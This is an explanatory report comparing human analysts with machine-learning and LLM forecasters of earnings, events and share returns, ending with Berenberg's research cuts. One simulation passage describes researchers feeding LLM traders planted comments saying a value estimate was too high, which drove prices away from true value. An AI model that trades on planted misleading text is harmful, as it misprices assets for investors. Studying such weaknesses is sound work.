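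The common argument for analysts therefore ignores false alarms. A forecaster who is quick to see a break will also see breaks that aren't there, so a useful test has to count both missed breaks and false alarms. Ye's list of crises covers only serious events. Lee's test includes ordinary years, when most changes in growth soon fade, and analysts do badly in those years.

### Whether retraining or switching closes the gap

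One remedy is to select the amount of training history automatically. In the online appendix to that paper, Lee (2026) describes a model that tests several training windows, the longest three times as long as the shortest, and selects among them based on their accuracy on later data. Every quarter, the model also sets its neural network to the size that performed best in the previous quarter. Lee re-estimates the model quarterly for the whole market and yearly for individual companies.

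Such flexibility can help. *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, compared an algorithm with professional forecasters of US economic growth from 1995 to 2018. The algorithm's squared error was 15% lower than the median forecaster's, but only 4% lower when the researchers turned off its ability to switch. These were forecasts of GDP, not company earnings, but they suggest that much of a machine's advantage can come from this flexibility.

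Safeguards against bad forecasts limit this flexibility. Lee's procedure throws out any forecast at least five standard deviations above its own average over the past 20 quarters and uses the historical mean instead. This protects against absurd results, but it would also discard a correct forecast of something new, such as an unusually strong recovery after a long calm period.

Retraining also doesn't remove the need for analysts if the model depends on their forecasts. Lee's paper lists analysts' forecasts among the model's inputs, which would let the model pick up some of what analysts have noticed about a change. But the appendix describes adding survey forecasts only for inflation and GDP growth, so it is unclear how well the model would do after a break if analysts stopped publishing forecasts.

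Even a model designed to detect breaks needs data from after the break. If the old average is well known and the new one differs by one standard deviation of the usual noise, it takes about four independent observations to be reasonably sure that something has changed. Collecting them takes about a year for forecasts of next quarter's earnings and 20 years for five-year forecasts. Someone who understands why the relation changed, for instance because a patent expired or a rival entered the market, doesn't have to wait that long. Analysts are well placed to know such things, but so far their long-range forecasts offer little evidence that they use this knowledge well.

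## Year-ahead outlooks and reasoning about scenarios

An analyst who understands why an industry is changing should be able to warn investors before the change shows up in company accounts. Banks, fund managers and political-risk firms try to do this every December in their outlooks for the year ahead. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 outlooks published over ten years by 15 institutions, including Morgan Stanley, Citi, Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund and the advisory firm Teneo.

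Mouynes graded each outlook against a public list of criteria, and a second researcher graded it independently. Only about 22 of the 135 (16%) named the event that went on to move markets, and just three said how it would affect a portfolio. Mouynes also says that banks expected the S&P 500 to rise in 2022, when it fell 19%, and were too pessimistic about 2023, when it rose 24%. She calls this worse than a coin flip, but a coin flip would also be wrong both years a quarter of the time.

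### What the 16% leaves out

The 135 grades cover only about ten years, and the outlooks for any one year tend to succeed or fail together. If no outlook for 2020 named the pandemic, that one event accounts for about a tenth of the grades.

Mouynes doesn't explain in the article how she selected the outlooks or decided which event had moved markets in a given year. The choice of event can change an outlook's grade. For 2022, an outlook that warned only of inflation would pass if she chose inflation but fail if she chose the invasion of Ukraine or the rise in interest rates. Mouynes also runs a geopolitical advisory firm, which probably competes with some of the forecasters she graded.

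The 16% is based on hits and leaves out false alarms, so an outlook that lists fifty risks has a better chance of passing than one that lists only three. Mouynes sees this problem in the record of Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous for predicting a war between the US and Iran, but whose hundreds of other predictions are mostly wrong or unresolved. Banks raise false alarms too. Most big ones forecast a recession for 2023 that never came, and savers who stayed in cash missed the rally.

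A good score is also hard to define. If the event that ends up moving markets usually looks 15% likely in December, an honest forecaster will mention it but not predict it. A comparison with LLMs would help, but look-ahead contamination rules out testing them on past years. The first fair test would be to collect LLM outlooks for 2027 this December and grade them alongside the banks' outlooks a year later.

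Some firms were already scoring their yearly forecasts, although Mouynes says that nobody had kept score before her. Stratfor, a geopolitical research firm, publishes a yearly scorecard of its own forecast, most recently *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026). GZERO Media does the same for the ten top risks that its parent company, Eurasia Group, names each January. But these firms mark their own work, and some of their forecasts are hard to get wrong. Eurasia Group's top risk for 2025 was that a lack of international leadership would get worse, which GZERO's review described as "an easy call" and Mouynes would class as a theme rather than a forecast.

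### A share with three possible futures

Mouynes wants outlooks to list the events to watch for, what each would do to an investment and by when, and a probability where the evidence supports one. This is close to scenario reasoning, in which a forecaster sets out several distinct futures, gives each a probability, and forecasts the outcome in each.

Suppose an analyst is valuing a carmaker that sells most of its cars abroad. The analyst lists scenarios that don't overlap and that together cover everything important. The carmaker's new electric models may sell well, its sales may continue much as now, or a trade war may close its main export market. The analyst gives each scenario a probability and works out what the share would be worth today in that scenario by discounting the cash the company would produce. The expected value is the sum of these share values, each multiplied by its probability.

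| Future | Value of the share | Probability | Value × probability | New probability | Value × new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models sell well | 150 | 25% | 37.5 | 19.2% | 28.8 |
| Sales continue as now | 100 | 60% | 60.0 | 46.2% | 46.2 |
| Trade war | 20 | 15% | 3.0 | 34.6% | 6.9 |
| Expected value | | | 100.5 | | 81.9 |

A single piece of news could produce the new probabilities. Suppose the government of the main export market opens an investigation into car imports, and that this is three times as likely if a trade war is coming as in either of the other scenarios. The weight on the trade war then triples from 15 to 45, while the other weights stay at 25 and 60. The probability of a trade war becomes 45/130, or about 35%, and the probabilities of the other two scenarios fall in proportion.

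The expected value falls from 100.5 to about 82, although the share is still worth 150, 100 or 20 depending on the scenario, and the company is selling as many cars as before. The most likely scenario is also the same, so an analyst who publishes only the value in that scenario will publish 100 both times.

In this example, a mistake about the trade war's probability matters more than a mistake about its effects. Each percentage point of probability shifted to the trade war lowers the share's expected value by about 0.95, while doubling the share's value in a trade war, from 20 to 40, raises the expected value by only 3 at the original probabilities. Investors can also infer a probability from the price. If the share trades at 90 and they agree on the three values and on the odds between the two better futures, the price implies a 26% chance of a trade war. An investor who puts the chance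 at 15% should buy and one who puts it at 35% should sell, even if they agree about the company's earnings in every future.

The list of scenarios can also be wrong. If the analyst has overlooked a 10% chance that the shares become worthless, the original value should have been about 90.

### Whether people foresee events without precedent

One argument for leaving this work to people is that the future may have no precedent, so a model that learns from past data could not estimate its probability. This is true of a model trained only on company accounts, which can go on applying old patterns after a structural break. But the argument favors people only if they do better without a precedent, and their record is weak. Most of the outlooks in Mouynes's sample missed the event that mattered, and analysts in Bianchi and colleagues' data did not foresee how bad the recessions of 2008 and 2020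 would be.

*Long range subjective probability* (2016) analyzes forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about world politics over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where expertise gave no advantage.

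A likely reason is that building a bomb takes years and leaves signs a specialist can recognize, whereas borders may stay fixed for decades and then change suddenly. If so, an analyst's knowledge should help most with slow processes, such as a rival building factories, and least with sudden changes. But people who say this work needs human judgment usually have the sudden changes in mind.

Even the specialists' success depends on whether a few rare events happened. The researchers recalculated the scores for alternative histories and found that the specialists would have had a larger lead if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but a nuclear war by then would have eliminated their lead. Twenty-five years of outcomes were therefore not enough to settle the ranking.

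Experts also have predictable biases. The business school IMD lists three that affect former ambassadors and intelligence officials who brief company boards. They give too much weight to the latest dramatic event, look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and fit everything to one historical analogy. Chief Executive's *(Dis)Trusting Geopolitical Experts and Models* recommends scenario analysis because experts and models both have limits. But it argues that no five-year geopolitical plan is meaningful, and advises companies to quickly assess the effects of events as they happen. Investors can't avoid forecasting the distant years this way, because share prices already reflect expectations about them.

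### Who decides which causes matter

The other argument for human analysts is that someone must choose which causes to consider before any calculation starts. In the carmaker example, the analyst chose to consider a trade war and not a battery shortage. Knowing the people involved can help with such choices. Mouynes gives the example of a leader who prolongs a ruinous war because ending it would threaten his coalition, his liberty or his fortune. A forecaster who looks only at the country's economic interests will expect peace too soon.

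The same event can affect a company's value differently depending on its cause. Suppose a bank is worth 120 if interest rates rise because the economy is booming, and 60 if they rise because inflation is out of control. If booms account for 70% of the cases in which rates rise and inflation accounts for the other 30%, the bank is worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 60 = 102 in a scenario specified only as "interest rates rise". An investor who knows why rates rose would use 120 or 60 instead.

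Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes two kinds of forecast that scenarios tend to mix. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if an event occurs, whatever its cause, while a causal forecast estimates the effect of the event itself. The 102 is a conditional forecast, so it doesn't show what higher rates alone would do to the bank.

An investor usually needs only the conditional forecast, because buying a share does not affect interest rates. A manager deciding whether to build a factory needs the causal one. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation of a firm that sells AI forecasts, directs users to one tool for conditions in the world and another for choices they control. Investors can therefore do without some of the causal judgment that the argument for human analysts relies on.

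Software can also consider more causes at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast. Alexander suggests that an AI could cheaply forecast them all, and that changing one condition while holding the rest fixed would turn conditional forecasts into causal ones. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. A person or a program still has to choose the ten conditions, and people may not choose well, since 84% of the outlooks didn't name the event that mattered.

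### Calibrated probabilities for earnings

Probabilities like the carmaker's 15% are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single forecast can't be checked this way. It takes roughly 25 independent events to tell whether the events a forecaster gives a 15% chance actually happen 15% or 35% of the time. With one big event a year, that would take 25 years, and most outlooks don't give probabilities at all.

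In *You have a point*, Dichev, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a machine-learning model that forecasts a probability for every possible earnings-per-share figure instead of one number. Their data cover 283,356 company-quarters from 2001 to 2021. They tested the model on each year from 2011, training it each time on the previous ten years.

To check calibration, they found the 5th percentile of the model's EPS forecast for each company, then calculated the percentage of companies that reported that figure or less. For a well-calibrated model, this is close to 5%. They repeated the check at 10%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and plotted the actual percentages against the predicted ones. Perfect calibration gives a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Their line had a slope of 0.973 and an intercept of 0.003.

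Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because someone could achieve it by giving every company the same historical spread of results, which reveals nothing about any one company. Dichev and colleagues also used a score that rewards forecasts for being both narrow and calibrated. For a forecast of a single number, this score equals the absolute error. The average of the model's distribution scored 18% better than a linear formula with the same inputs, and the full distribution scored 36% better.

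The researchers then used the model to judge the EPS ranges that managers publish. For the first quarter of 2018, Delta Air Lines' managers gave a 10-cent range.

| Range for Delta's EPS | Chance of containing the result, according to the model |
|---|---|
| $0.65 to $0.75 (managers' range) | 28% |
| $0.57 to $0.96 | 80% |
| $0.46 to $1.08 | 95% |

Delta was typical. Across about 15,000 ranges, the median chance of containing the actual result was 30%, and 30.2% of the ranges did contain it. Managers in a survey that the researchers cite put the chance at 78% on average. Some managers may choose narrow ranges to look confident, but the survey suggests many underestimate how much earnings vary.

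The comparison is less fair to analysts, who usually publish single figures. Dichev and colleagues treated the gap between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts as a range, and its median chance of containing the result was 46%. If seven analysts, the average number per company, each drew a figure at random from the true distribution, their range would contain the result 75% of the time. But analysts aim for the middle of the distribution and read one another's reports, so their forecasts cluster. Disagreement among analysts therefore understates the uncertainty about earnings, but the 46% is not evidence that any one analyst was overconfident.

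The model would need redesigning if analysts stopped publishing, because its inputs include the latest analyst consensus and how much analysts disagree. It makes its forecasts just before companies announce their results, when the quarter is already over, so its calibration applies to surprises at that short horizon. Five-year probabilities would be much harder to check, because shocks that hit all companies at once leave few independent tests.

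### Language models against expert forecasters

Questions about world events directly test whether people or machines set better probabilities. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing contest in which LLMs and people forecast events that haven't happened yet, which rules out look-ahead contamination. Some questions come from datasets, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human experts are superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments, and they clearly beat the best LLM in the first round, in July 2024.

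ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)².

The p × (1 − p) part of the expected score is unavoidable, so only (f − p)² measures the forecaster's mistake. If the trade war's true probability is 35%, a forecast of 15% has an expected score of 0.2675, compared with 0.2275 for a perfect forecast. The mistake changes the carmaker's estimated value by 19 but adds only 0.04 to the expected score.

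Small gaps on this scale can matter to an investor. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that LLMs would catch up in November 2026. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, a gap of 0.017 would mean the LLMs were typically off by about 13 percentage points. An error that large in the trade war's probability changes the carmaker's value by about 12.

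LLMs closed most of this gap a few months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent news on them, has several models make forecasts, and then uses another LLM to weigh their reasoning, so a program already does part of the work of deciding which causes matter.

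Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better. The newest models answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

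Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. This seriously limits its use to investors, who can already see the prices and need to know when they are wrong. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. In one of its examples, they gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market's figure was in the low 90s. But being right about a near-certain event earns very little, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets the worst possible score.

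The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best bots against a team of professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
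| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but few investors could hire people of that standard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, which was open to the public. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that LLMs couldn't compete with the best people, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

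### How far the results reach

ForecastBench asks for forecasts on each dataset question at eight dates, from 7 days to ten years ahead. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so nobody can score their three-year forecasts before July 2027 or their five-year forecasts before July 2029. New AI systems join the main ranking 50 days after their first forecasts, so their early scores come from questions lasting a few weeks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions are mostly the shortest ones and those from datasets. The Metaculus questions are also short-term.

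These results are weak evidence about who would forecast better over five years. Over a few weeks most things stay roughly as they are, so a system that quickly looks up the latest figures and the usual rate of change will do well. That advantage should shrink over five years, but people's advantages may shrink faster. This happened with earnings forecasts in de Silva and Thesmar's study, where analysts beat a random forest at one year but did much worse than it at three.

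Scenario reasoning also depends on conditional forecasts, such as the estimate that the carmaker's share is worth 20 if there is a trade war. LLMs are weak at these. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed to partly misunderstand what was being asked. The experts he interviewed expect gradual improvement but think LLMs are still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

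It is also studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how much that change matters, which they can't do with a real economy.

Alexander reports that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. One miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest poor calibration. An investor valuing a chipmaker or a software company needs to know how likely such advances are, and either group's estimate would have been too low.

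## What a more accurate forecast is worth to an investor

An investor can forecast a company's profits better than every analyst and earn nothing from it, because the share price may already reflect the better forecast. Suppose a share trades at 20 times the earnings per share that investors expect next year. Analysts forecast $2.50, a model forecasts $2.60, and the model turns out to be right. If investors believe the analysts, the share costs $50 and later rises to $52, a gain of 4%. If they already expect $2.60, the share already costs $52, and the model's forecast earns the investor nothing even though it is just as accurate.

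For an investor, then, the forecast to beat is the one implied by the price, which nobody publishes. Ham estimated it from the way prices react to quarterly results. If a company reports $2.60 and its share barely moves, investors must have expected about $2.60. He treated their expectation as a weighted average,

expectation = w × analysts' forecast + (1 − w) × machine forecast

and looked for the w that best explained returns over the three days around each announcement. Investors gave the best machine forecast almost four times as much weight as the analysts', so w was about 20%. In the example they would expect $2.58, the share would cost $51.60, and the model's owner would gain 0.8% instead of 4%. At companies where institutions such as funds owned an above-median part of the shares, w was only about 5%, and the gain shrinks to 0.2%.

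Investors may simply have learned to discount analysts' optimism, without using machine learning. Ham's estimate also covers only forecasts for the next quarter. The published version, *Expectations Matter*, concludes that prices correct for most of analysts' predictable error, and that some of the correction takes up to nine months.

### Why prices can't reflect everything

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explained why prices must contain some error. If prices reflected all information, an investor who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, the information could never get into prices. Prices must therefore be just wrong enough to repay investors for their research.

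Something also has to hide what informed investors know, or everyone else could infer it from the price. *Listening to the Noise in Financial Markets* (2023) summarizes the usual explanation, which is that some people trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value. When a price rises, an outsider can't tell whether the buyer is an informed investor or a pension fund with money to invest.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, buying information and free-riding on the price are equally attractive when

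V(price only) / V(informed) = e^(2ac)

where V is the variance of what the share will pay out, as seen by each kind of investor, a is their aversion to risk and c is the cost of the information. If a × c is 0.05, the ratio is 1.105, so someone who sees only the price faces 10.5% more variance. If the information becomes half as expensive, more investors buy it and the gap falls to 5.1%. Cheaper research makes prices more accurate and leaves less for each researcher to earn.

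A speaker at a policy session published by the Atlanta Fed (2026) said that AI greatly reduces the cost of acquiring information, and listed lower financing costs for companies among the likely benefits. Companies would gain partly at the expense of people who make a living from forecasting.

Knowing much more than prices reflect may not be worth much to an investor. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, estimated that a typical investor's own information is much more informative than the price but has little value to the investor. The likely reason is that acting on it means taking risk.

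### An AI analyst for 3,300 mutual funds

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, researchers at Stanford and Boston College, tried to measure how much fund managers lose by not fully processing public information, which they call the information's shadow price. According to Walsh's *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (2025), Stanford's own account, they first trained a model on data from 1980 to 1990 to relate 170 public variables to later share returns. The variables ranged from interest rates and credit ratings to the tone of managers' calls with investors. CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) adds that the model was a random forest, that the researchers retrained it every year on all the data up to that point, and that its inputs included analysts' forecasts.

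The model then adjusted the holdings of about 3,300 actively managed US share funds, once a quarter, from 1990 to 2020:

- It sorted shares into ten groups by expected return.
- Where it could, it swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar shares with better prospects.
- It sold the worst holdings and put the money in an index fund.
- It kept the fund's basic features, such as its risk level and number of shares.

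After each quarter the researchers recorded the gain and reset the portfolio to what the manager actually held.

The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The model added $17.1 million a quarter on top of that, and it did better than 93% of managers over the life of their funds. The average fund charged $3.6 million a quarter in fees, so the model's gain was 4.75 times the fee. At a fee of 1% of assets a year, the gain would be 4.75% of assets a year, which is very large for this industry. The researchers spent a year looking for a mistake and didn't find one.

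Their interpretation, following Grossman and Stiglitz, is that if managers passed up $17.1 million a quarter, using the information must have cost them at least that much. DeHaan says a firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough quantitative specialists. That is doubtful for the early years, because the standard version of the random forest dates from 2001, so a firm could not have hired specialists to use it in 1990. Part of the $17.1 million is probably the value of a method that did not yet exist, rather than the cost of processing information.

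The model also did less stock picking than the headline suggests. It relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume. According to McKenna (2025), in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager*, it improved most portfolios by lowering their risk, replacing holdings it rated poorly with index funds. When the researchers let it choose whole portfolios, it put 42% of the money in index funds on average and did just as well. Much of its value apparently came from avoiding shares it rated poorly.

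The researchers stress that it was a thought experiment in which one fund at a time had a tool that no rival had. Noh told Stanford that the tool would lose much of its advantage if all investors had it. DeHaan told McKenna that regulated firms can't simply start using a new model, and that large funds may find it inefficient to trade the smaller shares that are most often mispriced.

### Returns from analysts' errors

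The Stanford model forecast returns directly, whereas Van Binsbergen and colleagues tested whether better earnings forecasts lead to returns. Each month they sorted shares into five groups by how far analysts' earnings forecasts exceeded those of the researchers' random forest model, averaged over horizons from one quarter to two years. In the table, sensitivity is how much a group tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%.

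| Analysts' forecasts compared with the machine's | Average return in the following month | Sensitivity to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Least optimistic fifth | 1.32% | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.98% | 0.97 |
| Third | 0.79% | 1.09 |
| Fourth | 0.47% | 1.22 |
| Most optimistic fifth | −0.14% | 1.46 |

An investor who bought the first group and bet against the last would have earned 1.46% a month from 1986 to 2019, before costs. Almost two thirds of that comes from the drop between the third group and the last. To earn that part, an investor has to borrow and sell the most overrated shares, which many mutual funds can't do. A fund that only buys shares can still avoid the last group, much as the Stanford model sold its worst holdings.

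This result is partly compatible with Ham's finding that prices already correct for most of the error, because the two cover different horizons. Ham tested next-quarter forecasts. In van Binsbergen and colleagues' regressions, analysts' errors at two quarters, three quarters and two years significantly predicted returns, while those at one quarter and one year did not. Investors seem to correct for analysts' optimism better in near-term forecasts than in longer-term ones. However, when the researchers compared portfolios instead, one-quarter errors were also associated with a significant return.

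An investor can profit from a two-year forecast before the two years are up. Most of the return came in the first months after the stocks were sorted, then faded quickly. Analysts usually cut their optimistic forecasts as the target date approaches, and prices fall as they do, so the investor profits from these revisions.

When Van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced the machine's forecast with the earnings companies later reported, which no investor could have known in advance, the returns became many times larger. Prices therefore leave out a great deal about future earnings, and a forecast much better than today's would earn the first investor to have it far more than 1.46% a month.

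Ham linked forecasts to returns in another way, through the implied cost of capital. This is the discount rate at which a company's forecast cash flows add up to today's share price, so it is the return a buyer would earn if the forecasts were right. Machine forecasts made it a better predictor of differences in returns between companies. The improvement was large for the smallest fifth of companies and indistinguishable from zero for the largest.

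### Trading costs and small companies

Machine forecasts are therefore most useful where trading is most expensive. Betting on one group of shares and against another takes four trades for every pair of positions, one to open and one to close each side. The monthly cost is

4 × share of positions replaced × cost per trade.

If the investor replaces half the positions each month and each trade costs 0.25%, trading costs total 0.5% a month, which leaves 0.96% of the 1.46% return. If the investor replaces all the positions and each trade costs 0.4%, the total is 1.6% and the strategy loses money. Borrowing the overrated shares costs extra.

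Trading costs matter even more for signals that change every day, such as those from news headlines. Replacing all the positions daily at 0.25% a trade would cost 1% a day.

A large order also moves the price against the buyer. Kadan and Manela (2021), in *Liquidity and the Strategic Value of Information*, show that the value of information about a share depends on the volatility of its price divided by how far each trade moves that price. If a small company's share is twice as volatile as a large one's but each dollar traded moves its price ten times as far, information about the small company is worth a fifth as much. The value of information rises sharply in crises and on earnings announcement days.

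If a fund can buy only $1 million of a small company's shares without pushing up the price, a good forecast that earns 5% on them makes $50,000. The fund would need 40 such forecasts a year to pay for a $2 million research team.

### A break-even rule

The same arithmetic gives a general rule:

assets needed = yearly cost of forecasting / extra yearly return.

A team that costs $2 million a year and adds 0.1% to annual returns breaks even when the fund has $2 billion in assets. A fund with $500 million would gain $500,000 a year and spend $2 million. An investor can use the same calculation to compare analysts with a machine, and with a combination of the two. All the figures in the next table are invented.

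| Forecasting effort | Yearly cost | Extra yearly return | Assets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | $2.0 million | 0.10% | $2.0 billion |
| Machine | $0.5 million | 0.08% | $0.6 billion |
| Both | $2.5 million | 0.15% | $1.7 billion |
| Adding analysts to the machine | $2.0 million | 0.07% | $2.9 billion |

The combined return is less than the sum of the two separate returns because analysts and the machine find some of the same errors. The last row is therefore the relevant one for a fund that already has a machine. A fund with $2 billion would earn $0.5 million after costs by using both, compared with $1.1 million by using the machine alone. The analysts add more than they cost only if the fund has more than $2.9 billion.

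That threshold depends on the horizon. In de Silva and Thesmar's tests, analysts' forecasts improved a model greatly at one year but hardly at all at three. If analysts added 0.01% instead of 0.07%, the fund would need $20 billion. Lv (2024) estimates that getting analysts' reports early can bring significant profits and that the reports are most valuable in the week after a company announces its results.

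The rule overstates the gain for large funds, because their trades move prices. Suppose the analysts' extra return of 0.1% falls by 0.01 percentage points for every billion dollars invested. The gain in millions of dollars is then A − 0.1 × A², where A is assets in billions. This exceeds the $2 million cost only between about $2.8 billion and $7.2 billion in assets, and the profit peaks at just $0.5 million, at $5 billion. Different investors can therefore put very different values on the same data, as Farboodi, Singal and colleagues found in *Valuing Financial Data*.

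A bigger practical problem is that a fund can't reliably detect such a small extra return. If a fund's return differs from its benchmark's by about 2 percentage points in a typical year, it takes roughly (2 × 2 / 0.1)² = 1,600 years of results to be reasonably sure that an extra 0.1% is real. Forecast accuracy is far easier to check because a team makes thousands of forecasts, so a fund has to measure accuracy and then guess how much it adds to returns.

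A forecast is also worth less the longer the price takes to correct. If a share is 10% too cheap and the price corrects within three months, the investor earns 10% and can use the money again. If it takes three years, the return is about 3.2% a year, and much else can happen to the company in the meantime. Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, found that funds respond to this. Funds that adopted AI gathered more information about near-term earnings and less about the long term, and prices came to reflect the near term better and the long term worse. Pricing errors about distant earnings may therefore become more common, but the funds with the best tools have the least reason to look for them.

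### When many investors use the same model

The machine's extra return of 0.08% in the table applies if few other investors have a similar one. If rivals adopt similar machines and the return falls to 0.02%, the fund needs $2.5 billion instead of $0.6 billion. This crowding may also change how well prices reflect information.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, whose co-authors include the MIT finance professor Andrew Lo, simulated a market in which more and more traders are LLMs. It has a single share, whose true value is 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and falls to 90 after two thirds. The other traders buy and sell at random. In each of 100 rounds the price moves according to

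new price = old price + d × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

where d sets how strongly orders move the price. Each LLM sees recent prices, its own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value.

As LLMs replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap was about 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depended on how aggressively each model traded on a gap. A smaller gap is good for the market but bad for anyone hoping to profit, because little mispricing remains. The design nearly guaranteed that the gap would shrink, since the researchers gave every LLM a decent estimate of the right price.

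The researchers then added eight comments to what every LLM read in every round, each saying the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The more LLMs traded, the further the price was from the true value. With only LLMs trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The LLMs' orders had always pushed the price toward the true value before, but now did so 68% of the time with Gemini, 54% with Haiku and 42% with Sonnet. The comments told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measures how well they follow instructions. But investors' models do read the same news as each other, and some of it is wrong.

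Adding more models doesn't cure such errors if the models make them together. For N models whose errors each have variance s² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / N.

Averaging more models reduces only the part of the error variance that the models don't share. In a separate test, seven LLMs responded to 64 market scenarios, and the researchers measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value didn't explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged. The average of ten models would therefore have a variance of 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were unrelated.

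More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If these results hold, a fund can't avoid crowding by switching to another company's model. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the published significance levels, because the 21 pairs in the test come from only seven models.

An investor with a separate source of information could profit from a mistake that other investors share, but only by holding the position while they push the price further from its accurate level. Analysts who talk to customers and managers may be most valuable in this situation, although the simulation measured the accuracy of prices, not traders' earnings.

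In other experiments, AI agents herded less than people did and relied more on their own information (Hansen and Lee, 2025, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*). But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLMs that trade, cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when those ratings were in the material they read. If that is common, analysts' optimism could spread to every fund whose model reads their reports. The survey found no study that measured herding among LLMs trading in live markets.

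## Research cuts at Berenberg and the demand for analysts

Banks, like funds, have to judge whether their analysts earn more than they cost. On November 5, 2026, the Hamburg private bank Berenberg cut about 30 of its roughly 100 equity research staff. Butcher (2026) reported the figures for the recruitment site eFinancialCareers in *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research*, and put total job losses at about 40.

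Berenberg didn't say how many analysts it dismissed. A spokesperson said the bank was "actively integrating cutting-edge AI into our research capabilities" and adjusting its teams to match, while offering clients the same service. The spokesperson thus linked the cuts to AI but didn't say that software now does the dismissed analysts' work.

Ghose (2026), a former sell-side analyst, gave a second account in *Investment Research* a few days later. Ghose took the numbers from Butcher's article, so there is still only one source for the size of the cuts. The post is more useful on the bank's finances.

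### What else could explain the cuts

Ghose attributes much of the decision to Berenberg's own circumstances. The bank's net profit averaged €82 million a year over the past decade but fell to €20 million in 2025 because of write-downs and old problems. Its management changed in 2026 after German regulators raised concerns about earlier accounts, and the head of its European investment bank left in October. The cuts would save €6 million a year, or 30% of the 2025 profit, if each of the 40 people cost €150,000 a year, an assumed but plausible figure. But Berenberg earned about €40 million in the first half of 2026, so it wasn't short of money in November, and the new managers' doubts about an expensive department fit the timing better.

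After Europe's MiFID II rules separated payments for research and trading in 2018, many fund managers bought less research. According to McGraw Hill's *Career Outlook for Equity Analysts* (2025), the number of equity analysts at the world's largest banks fell by more than 30% in a decade, with the heaviest cuts in Europe and Asia. Euromoney's *Is the brain drain over?* puts the net loss between 2018 and 2021 at more than 7,500 years of experience. But Berenberg kept more than 90 people in equity research throughout, so the rules alone can't explain its cuts eight years later.

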